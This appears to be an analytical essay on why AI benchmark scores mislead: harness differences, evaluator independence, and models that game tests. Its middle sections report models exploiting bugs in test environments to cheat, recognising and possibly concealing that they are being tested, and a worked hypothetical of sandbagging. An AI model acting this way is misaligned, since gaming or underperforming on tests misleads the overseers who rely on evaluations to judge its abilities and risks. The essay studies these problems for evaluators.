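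The formula also assumes that one number describes a model's ability, so that a model that is better at mathematics is also better at everything else. This is roughly true. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula's predictions have an average R² of 0.81. But Claude models do better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench.

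Differences in what models are good at can distort the link between tests. If only Claude models had taken both SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench, their good programming scores and weaker image scores would make GeoBench look too hard. The estimated ability of a Gemini model that had taken only GeoBench would then be too high, because the test would be treated as harder than it is. Adding more Claude models would make the result look more precise without correcting it. The evaluator would need models with different strengths to take both tests.

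The choice of benchmarks matters too. Splitting one benchmark into two halves would double the weight of its subject without adding any new answers. Ho and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by repeatedly leaving out random groups of benchmarks. The estimated rate of progress mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. This suggests that the result doesn't depend heavily on any single benchmark, but it can't show how adding kinds of work that none of the benchmarks cover would change the result.

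Finally, many of the scores come from outside sources that do not use the same harness for every model. The formula has no term for the harness, so it counts any advantage from a better harness as the model's ability.

### Moving from Vivaria to Inspect

METR checked how much its change of software had affected the time horizons by running five models on the original tasks with both systems:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
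|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min |

GPT-4o's horizon is about a third shorter with Inspect than with Vivaria, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's is about a third longer. These differences are well within the usual confidence intervals, but those intervals mostly reflect the choice of tasks, and the tasks here were the same. METR therefore compared each model's success rates task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. For the other three models, including Sonnet 4.5, chance could explain the difference. METR concluded that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts.

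METR also ran three models on the new suite with both systems, and the choice of system made little difference. GPT-4o had a horizon of six minutes with Vivaria and five with Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 56 and 57, and o3 had 116 and 119. The advantage o3 had with Vivaria on the old tasks disappeared. METR could not have corrected for the change of software with a fixed percentage adjustment, because the effect varied between models and apparently between sets of tasks.

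A more common complaint about METR's results is that its harnesses are too simple. Companies put a lot of work into their own coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so models might do better with those. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this on version 1.1 of the suite.

METR normally uses two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5.

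Neither company's tool was clearly better. METR repeatedly resampled its results, as it does for its confidence intervals, and Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result.

Judging from the transcripts, one reason may be that both tools are designed mainly for people who check in on the work, while METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 often ended its work in Codex by offering to do more if the user wanted, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes kept to a poor plan until it had completed every step. METR expects that small changes could make both tools moderately better at its tasks. It also did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that may work better with Codex.

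METR's preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so METR chooses between harnesses for each model using a separate set of tasks. Earlier results were not strictly uniform either, since METR slightly modified its harness for o1 and o1-preview, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The series is best understood as comparing models that had similar but not identical help.

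### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The harness made a much bigger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal. The score compares how many actions a model and a human need. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra's best score on the same private games was 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with a harness called the Provider Adapter.

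With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. When the history gets too long, the adapter compacts it by replacing earlier material with a shorter version.

OpenAI had argued for these two features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this test on its own model, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra suggest the same effect.

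ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
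| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored far higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter was also cheaper at every reasoning level. The test was saturated with the adapter, so scores barely differed between reasoning levels, whereas they differed widely on the same games with the Standard harness.

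Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning on the Standard harness. ARC Prize does not explain why. Without private reasoning, the model may have put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9% and said that Astra "saturates" the test. Many people compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. When both models use the Standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large gain, but more than a third of Astra's apparent lead over Sol came from the change of harness.

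Even the results with better memory aren't directly comparable. Sol's 38.3% comes from OpenAI's tests on the public games, and Astra's 99.9% comes from ARC Prize's tests on private ones. To measure the improvement under those conditions, someone would have to run Sol with the Provider Adapter on the private games.

### A common harness or the developer's best

ARC Prize argues that a shared, minimal harness makes comparisons between companies fair. If each developer supplied its own, a company could move up the ranking without improving its model, by improving its harness or spending more on testing. ARC Prize also believes that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the minimal harness.

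But a shared harness does not affect all models equally. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning, so a harness that deletes it puts them in conditions they were not trained for. Another company's model might be affected much less. The Standard harness therefore favours models that work well without the deleted reasoning.

Results from the public *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* give some idea of how common such differences are. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used its data on 18 models, many of them tested with more than one harness, and found that changing the harness substantially reordered the models on most of the benchmarks. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, switching from a general-purpose harness to a specialised one helped some models and hurt others. In the most extreme cases, the right harness gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

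Gundlach and colleagues also found that harnesses explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did. This result needs caution for two reasons. Most harnesses in the data appear on only one benchmark, so their effect is hard to separate from the benchmark's difficulty, and Claude Opus carried out the analysis, under the researchers' guidance. The finding that models change rank between harnesses is easier to check, and is enough on its own to cast doubt on a ranking from a single harness.

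The right setup depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends the strongest credible setup for finding out what a model can do. For comparing models, it recommends fixed tasks, scoring and budgets, with either one shared harness or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance. It cites METR's time horizons as a good example of such a comparison, partly because METR reported its move to Inspect and reran models.

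OpenAI benefits from some of this advice. It asks evaluators to test its models with Codex as a minimum, and its models score higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the settings it recommends. But the basic argument holds for any developer's model. If a model can complete an attack only when the harness preserves its memory, a test without that feature will miss a real danger. The playbook also cites a UK AISI hacking test in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at that limit, so they are a lower bound on what the model can do.

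METR's results with Claude Code and Codex show that a developer's own harness is not always the strongest, so an evaluator who wants to measure a model's maximum performance has to try several harnesses and take the best result, as Gundlach and colleagues recommend. To predict a model's performance in ordinary use, they recommend testing it with the harness that people will actually use.

Over several years, keeping the same harness and changing it can both distort the trend. If evaluators keep an old harness while developers train models for new conditions, the scores may increasingly understate what the newest models can do. If evaluators always switch to the best harness available, the scores will reflect improvements in the harness as well as in the models. Those improvements are relevant to how dangerous AI systems have become, but not to how much the models themselves have improved.

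ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score and labels each one. This keeps the older series going and shows what a model can do with its developer's features, but it costs more. Astra's runs at all six levels cost about $240,000 with the Standard harness and $118,000 with the Provider Adapter. An evaluator with less money could run a few old and new models on both versions of the harness whenever it changes. The choice of models would matter, since METR found in its own test that the same software change could shorten one model's horizon by a third and lengthen another's by nearly as much.

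## When the model or its developer works to the test

A better harness raises a model's score by letting it use abilities it already has. Scores can also rise without any such ability, because the model gets around a task or recognises the test, or because the developer trained for the test or chose which results to publish. Safeguards can lower scores, since a model that refuses a task gets no credit even if it could do it.

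### Three ways to score cheating

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the test environment, than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
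| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

Each rule rests on a different assumption about how the model would have done if it could not cheat. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it would have failed every time, although a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved. Leaving them out assumes that it would have succeeded as often as it did when it worked honestly, which is doubtful if models cheat mainly when they are stuck. Counting them as successes assumes either that the model would have solved every one of these tasks or that getting around a test is as good as doing the work, which it isn't for someone who needs a working program.

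An invented example shows how much the scoring of cheating matters. A model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a human 16 hours. It solves 40 honestly, fails 30 without cheating, and cheats on the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator drops those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With a slope of 0.6, METR's formula turns these rates into time horizons of about 8, 26 and 66 hours. The model's honest ability lies between 8 and 66 hours, provided the reviewers caught all the cheating. Any cheating they missed counts as success under all three rules, so even the lowest figure can be too high.

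METR said none of its three figures was robust, because they depended heavily on which attempts it detected as cheating and how it treated them. The 71-hour figure also has a very wide interval because it lacked data on several long tasks. The 270-hour figure is far beyond what the suite can measure.

METR relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This fits the strictest figure, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. But OpenAI, whose model METR was testing, had shared those benchmark scores with it.

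Cheating can also distort comparisons between successive versions of a model. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then lowered it to about 6 after human reviewers disallowed successes that came from cheating. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon nearly doubled if such successes don't count, and grew more than twentyfold if they do. An evaluator who failed to notice the cheating would have reported the larger increase as a gain in ability.

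An outside evaluator can do much about this on its own. It can read transcripts, close loopholes before the next round, and publish the score under each rule. It can also make the instructions clearer, since METR believes the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat.

Some cheating is easier to spot in a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought, which outsiders can't see unless the developer shares it. METR also welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, because such training could pressure a model to conceal its intentions, making the text less useful.

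### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Evaluators usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions being tested in its chain of thought.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by a member of Apollo Research, contrasts the 20.6% with 1 to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Forkast, Apollo found that two later models, a checkpoint of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, expressed awareness of an alignment test in 43% and 16% of samples, respectively.

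The drop from 43% to 16% could mean that Sol recognised fewer tests, or that it mentioned its suspicions less often. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness. Anthropic looked for unspoken suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview by examining the model's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. According to the online notes *Evaluation Awareness*, about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests showed Anthropic signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested.

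The rate of awareness also depends on the test. In one of Apollo's experiments, GPT-5.5 learned that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. It showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. The definition can also change. In September, OpenAI (2026) revised the system card for GPT-6 Astra to separate "oversight gaming" from cases it had flagged only as "metagaming" and, to reduce confusion, removed a plot comparing an earlier metric.

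Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on this is mixed. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly in Apollo's experiment, scoring 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are in a test.

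Anthropic got a different result when it suppressed one internal representation of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the company's finding that this led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior". Hobbhahn reports an effect in the same direction for covert harmful behaviour. Altering a model's activations may affect more than its awareness of being tested, but the two results are a good reason to distrust favourable scores on tests of how a model tends to behave. The evidence that awareness of being tested lowers capability scores is weaker so far.

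If models start to hold back on tests, which evaluators call sandbagging, comparisons between versions could be badly misleading. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks when it tries and 30% when it recognises a test and holds back. If it recognises the test in 10% of runs, it scores 57%. Its successor solves 70% when it tries and 35% when it holds back, but it recognises the test in half of all runs, so it scores 52.5% despite being the more capable model. The successor would have scored higher if both had recognised the test equally often. To correct the comparison, the evaluator would have to know how often each model recognised the test and how much this changed its performance. Counting remarks in the chain of thought does not establish either.

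Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing of Opus 4.6, but it saw so much evaluation awareness that it did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Evaluators can make their tests harder to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), an open tool developed by the research programme LASR Labs with staff of UK AISI, uses transcripts from tests and from real use to measure how reliably a model recognises tests and how recognisable each test is. Evaluators could then rewrite the tests that are easiest to recognise. They can also vary what is at stake for the model, as Apollo did, and see whether its answers change.

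Outside evaluators can look directly for a model's awareness of being tested only if the developer shares the model's chain of thought or lets them study its internals. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research group IAPS, argues that Apollo, METR and the US government's CAISI lack the time and access to test for this awareness rigorously.

### Training towards a known test

Training a model on programming problems usually raises its score on programming tests, which is legitimate if the model also gets better at other programming. The score becomes misleading when the model improves only on one test's style of question.

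Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied the effect of training on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data but varied how much came from the arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from arena-style prompts, increased from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little, which suggests that much of the gain is specific to the arena.

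Developers don't have equal access to arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received 29.7%. A developer that runs its own model sees every prompt the arena sends to that model, and can see more prompts by entering more variants.

LMArena, the arena's operator, disputed the size of the gain. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and that a language model judges the answers, so the experiment does not show the same gain among human voters. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the arena. But two tests can give similar results for ordinary models and different results for a model trained to do well on one of them. The experiment shows that arena data helps with arena-style prompts, but it does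 not show how far any company rose on the real leaderboard by training on that data.

An outside evaluator can defend against this by writing new questions and keeping them private, or by checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before being shown them. A gap between a model's scores on public and private tasks is only a hint, as METR found with Opus 4.6. Private questions pass through the developer's servers during a test, so the evaluator still needs the developer to guarantee that it won't train on them.

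### Publishing the best of many variants

Even a developer that never trains on a test can gain from taking it repeatedly. LMArena let developers enter unreleased models under anonymous labels and did not require them to publish the scores of models they later dropped. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, just before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March.

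Suppose a developer enters several equally able variants. Each score is the true level plus some random error, and the developer publishes the highest. If Φ(x) is the probability that one variant's error is below x standard errors, the probability that all N errors are below x is Φ(x)^N, as long as the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The average of the highest error can be calculated from this:

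| Number of variants | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors |
| 10 | 1.54 standard errors |
| 27 | 2.0 standard errors |
| 50 | 2.25 standard errors |

With ten variants, the chance that none of them scores above its true level is 1 in 1,024. The first few extra variants add the most, and going from 27 to 50 makes little difference.

Singh and colleagues, many of whom work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, tested this by entering the same checkpoint of a small Cohere model twice without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The confidence intervals were about 21 points either way, which makes the standard error about 11. With that much noise, the best of ten identical copies would score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22. A 17-point lead on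 the usual rating scale means winning only about 52% of votes, but it can raise a model several places on a crowded leaderboard.

LMArena replied that the two intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can choose the higher of two scores benefits from that noise.

LMArena had a better case against the paper's simulation. The paper puts the expected gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objected that the result depends entirely on the spread of the simulated scores. A gain of 100 points with ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 with twenty requires only about 27. LMArena simulated identical variants using real arena data and found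 a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The formula gives the same result for a standard error of about 5 points.

In its note, LMArena also objects that the paper's simulation mixes lucky variants with variants that are truly better. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and random error has a standard deviation of another 10. The winner will score about 22 points above the group's average, and about half of that lead will reflect real quality. LMArena reasonably considers finding the best model part of a benchmark's job, but "best" here means most preferred by the arena's voters. Singh and colleagues also entered two variants of a larger Cohere model, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks, and these scored 1059 and 1097.

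New votes can remove the part of a score that came from luck. In its reply, LMArena promised that if more than ten models were tested in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had received 2,000 new votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) went further, marking the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. This works better if the old votes are discarded. If LMArena added 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones, about three-fifths of the original luck would remain in the score, while a score based only on the new votes would contain none of it.

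The label does not show how many variants a developer tried. LMArena's first defence was that it publishes only the score of the model the developer releases. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by this answer because it does not address the dozens of scores that a company may have quietly withdrawn. The public could use those scores to judge how good the company is at building models.

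Selection matters less on a fixed test because variants of one model face the same questions and tend to fail the same ones. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates that 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar the 27 are. Since outsiders don't know how many variants a developer tried, Yang and Chen ask how many it could have tried before its lead stopped being statistically convincing.

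The Open LLM Leaderboard ranks models by their average score on six benchmarks. In 391 of 394 examined cases of one model ranking just above another, the lead lacked statistical support even without any hidden variants. One of the three remaining leads would lose its support if the developer had tried three or more variants. Treating neighbouring places as a difference in ability is therefore a mistake even when there is no cherry-picking.

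A developer that wants to show its model is not dangerous might prefer the lowest score, and the lowest of ten scores would be about 1.5 standard errors too low. An evaluator can prevent this by publishing results for every checkpoint it receives, as UK AISI did with its two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, or by testing the chosen version again on new tasks. The evaluator can't count the variants a developer tried on its own computers, so the developer would have to disclose that number.

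### Safeguards that lower scores

On 2 November 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm covering chips and AI, released GDPx, a test that gives models long tasks in realistic workplaces, with a default limit of eight hours. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the test covers eleven equally weighted fields and that models get three attempts at each task, with the score reflecting success on a single attempt. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, from the Turkish technology site Tamindir, lists the top scores as 12% for Claude Opus 5.5, 10.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 9.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

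According to SemiAnalysis, safety filters held back both Opus 5.5 and Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. When SemiAnalysis left out these three fields, Astra moved from third place to first. Gemini 4 Carbon did best in biology, which SemiAnalysis attributes to the model's looser filters.

In the published averages, Opus led Astra by 2.4 points over eleven fields, or about 26 points in total. Astra led on the eight fields that SemiAnalysis kept, so Opus must have outscored it by more than 26 points combined in the three that SemiAnalysis left out. Astra's filters may have blocked more tasks in those fields, or Opus may have been better at them. The overall ranking is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

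Leaving out the affected fields makes the ranking fairer for the remaining eight, but it doesn't show which model is best at biology. For a customer who needs help with biology, a refusal is a failure, so the full score is the right one to use. Filters can also distort comparisons over time. If a developer tightens them between two versions, the newer model may score lower in biology even though it is more capable in that field.

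Companies can also mix scores from versions of a model with different safeguards. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* found a footnote in OpenAI's launch comparison showing that some of Claude's cybersecurity scores came from Mythos, while the rest of the table used the public Claude Fable 5.1. Mythos is the same underlying model with fewer safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests. Its scores are a better guide to the model's ability, but a buyer of Fable 5.1 might not get the same results.

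Dropping tasks raises a similar problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that OpenAI's new Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had been used. The exclusion probably did not decide the order, since Fable would have had to average about 75 points more on those nine tasks than on the rest to catch up. Excluding tasks could change the order if the lead were smaller or more tasks were dropped.

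Evaluators can count refusals themselves and report the score with and without the affected tasks. OpenAI recommends that reports state how many samples were compromised by refusals. To find out what a closed model could have done on the refused tasks, evaluators need the developer to supply a version without the safeguards. OpenAI did this when it gave METR a "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final checkpoint. Running both versions on the same tasks would show how much of a low score comes from the safeguards.

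## Money, staff and ownership of tests: how evaluators depend on developers

METR could test GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards only because OpenAI chose to supply that version. Evaluators can also depend on developers for fees, computing power, future jobs and test questions. Any of these dependencies can bias a result without anyone falsifying a score, because an evaluator can choose an easier question, stop looking sooner, or describe an ambiguous finding more favorably.

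The direction of the bias depends on what the developer wants. An evaluator that wants to please the developer might overstate a model's ability in mathematics, because a high score helps sell the model, and understate its ability in weapons-related biology, because a low score makes the model easier to release.

### Payment by the developer

A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can hire a different one next time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) compares this with the way banks paid credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings. The agencies competed for the banks' business even though the US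 government had officially recognized them.

Frequent testing makes it more valuable for an evaluator to stay on good terms with the developer. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of rehiring its evaluator after each round. The evaluator can then expect nine more rounds on average (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9). If an unfavourable report cuts the chance of work in the next round to 60%, and the chance returns to 90% once the developer rehires, the expected number of rounds falls to six. The report therefore costs the evaluator an average of three future fees, while the evaluator earned only one fee for writing it.

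A firm with hundreds of clients could afford such a loss. But many AI evaluators are small and therefore vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Evaluators also have only a few developers of leading models to work for.

### Free computing and donated money

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It relies on donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. With that much money, METR could still pay its staff after a dispute with a developer.

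METR accepts free use of the developers' models, which can be worth a lot. ARC Prize's runs of a single model, GPT-6 Astra, cost about $358,000 in total. NPR reports that METR itself disclosed that free computing and its work with unreleased models incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies."

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, treat free computing as less secure than a grant, based on whether the provider can withdraw the resource at its own discretion. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control because it usually belongs to the evaluator for the funded period, and they count computing credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. They also cite Meredith Whittaker's earlier argument that researchers who depend on industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could end their access, even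 if nobody censors them.

Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure were at most partially independent. This is partly true by definition, because the study's criteria for independence include being able to continue without a provider's approval. The result does not show that any team changed its findings.

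Evaluators funded by donations still need developers to give them access. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give the non-profit SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power." A well-funded evaluator can refuse poor terms, but then it has no early result to publish, and the developer may find another evaluator that accepts them.

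Donors can have a stake in an evaluator's findings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A donor with shares in Anthropic could benefit from a favourable report on Anthropic or an unfavourable one on OpenAI. This possibility is a reason to ask what donors own, but it is not evidence that any of them has influenced a result.

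### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture, the first evaluator that Anthropic chose to embed, depends on Anthropic in more ways than METR does. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards.

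Accenture and Anthropic also have a joint business that promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. A damaging report could cost Accenture its evaluation fees and make the products its consultants recommend harder to sell. Accenture might be able to separate its evaluators from its consultants, but its management would still have an interest in both.

Accounting firms have faced the same conflict. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the following year after misleading investors about its finances. The US Congress then barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. The consulting fees may not have caused the bad audits, since the audit fees alone could have made Andersen reluctant to lose the client.

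NPR asked Anthropic and Accenture about their other business together. Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture referred NPR to press releases that did not address the potential conflict of interest.

Anthropic says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Until then, it plans to use different evaluators under different funding arrangements, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. METR funds its own work at Anthropic. Anthropic's deal with Accenture is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic's fees.

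Using evaluators with different funders could also help reveal bias. If Accenture and METR independently tested the same model for the same ability and got the same result, it would be hard to attribute that result to Anthropic's funding. The comparison would be much less useful if Accenture tested safeguards while METR studied automated research.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, says in its letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) that AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators or have "other significant commercial business" with them. It also says that evaluators should accept no reward that depends on their findings. More than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation organisations signed the letter.

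Accenture's joint business with Anthropic appears to break the condition on commercial ties, unless that business counts as insignificant. Its evaluation fee breaks none of the three conditions as long as the amount does not depend on the findings. The letter therefore allows a developer to choose and pay its own evaluator, as banks did with rating agencies, but it calls for funding arrangements that give evaluators confidence they will keep their funding after an unflattering report. A multi-year contract that the developer cannot cancel would be one way to do this.

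### Shares, jobs and friendships

Evaluators can also have a personal stake in the result. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer could lose money if a report delays an important release, and one who hopes to work there could lose the chance of a much better salary.

Hashim (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the median salary of American professors of philosophy, political science and economics ranges from $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Working at a company also gives researchers access to models and decisions they could not see from outside. Hashim compares this with regulators who move back and forth between an agency and the industry it oversees. Their incentives can shift too subtly for anyone to notice.

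Evaluations would be hard to staff without people who have such ties. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has been struggling to hire enough researchers. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Banning everyone who has worked for a developer would exclude some of the people who best understand its systems.

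Narrower rules would have fewer drawbacks. An evaluator could remove anyone negotiating a job with a developer from the team that assesses that developer, or require the developer's recent employees to wait a year or two before joining the team. Neither rule would address friendships. METR disclosed that some staff and collaborators on one project had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it worked in a shared research centre that also hosted some AI company staff. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills it needs against potential bias.

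Embedded assessment brings evaluators and developers closer still. Six METR researchers have work laptops and office space from Anthropic, and the company encourages its employees to treat them much like colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Staff can then more easily mention problems that outsiders would not think to ask about. After months of working together, however, the evaluators may find it harder to criticise the staff publicly, or may come to share their assumptions.

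### The rules in AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum has also published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. METR, SecureBio and Transluce have used it. The conditions include adequate access, computing power and time, and evaluator control over the scope, methods and presentation of the work. According to AEF-1, at least 20 business days are often necessary, five times what SecureBio got for Astra.

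Under the standard, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers specific ties, including whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the checklist misses some obvious conflicts. Its question about simultaneous work does not cover a job someone left last month, a recently completed consulting contract or a pending job offer. Scientific journals usually ask about earlier ties too. *PNAS*, for instance, considers interests from the 48 months before submission.

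According to Bak-Coleman, this gap has already mattered. He reports that one member of the team that evaluated AI research at Anthropic in autumn 2026 was discussing a job with the company. METR accurately answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. He also reports that a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR contributed to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist did not mention this earlier job.

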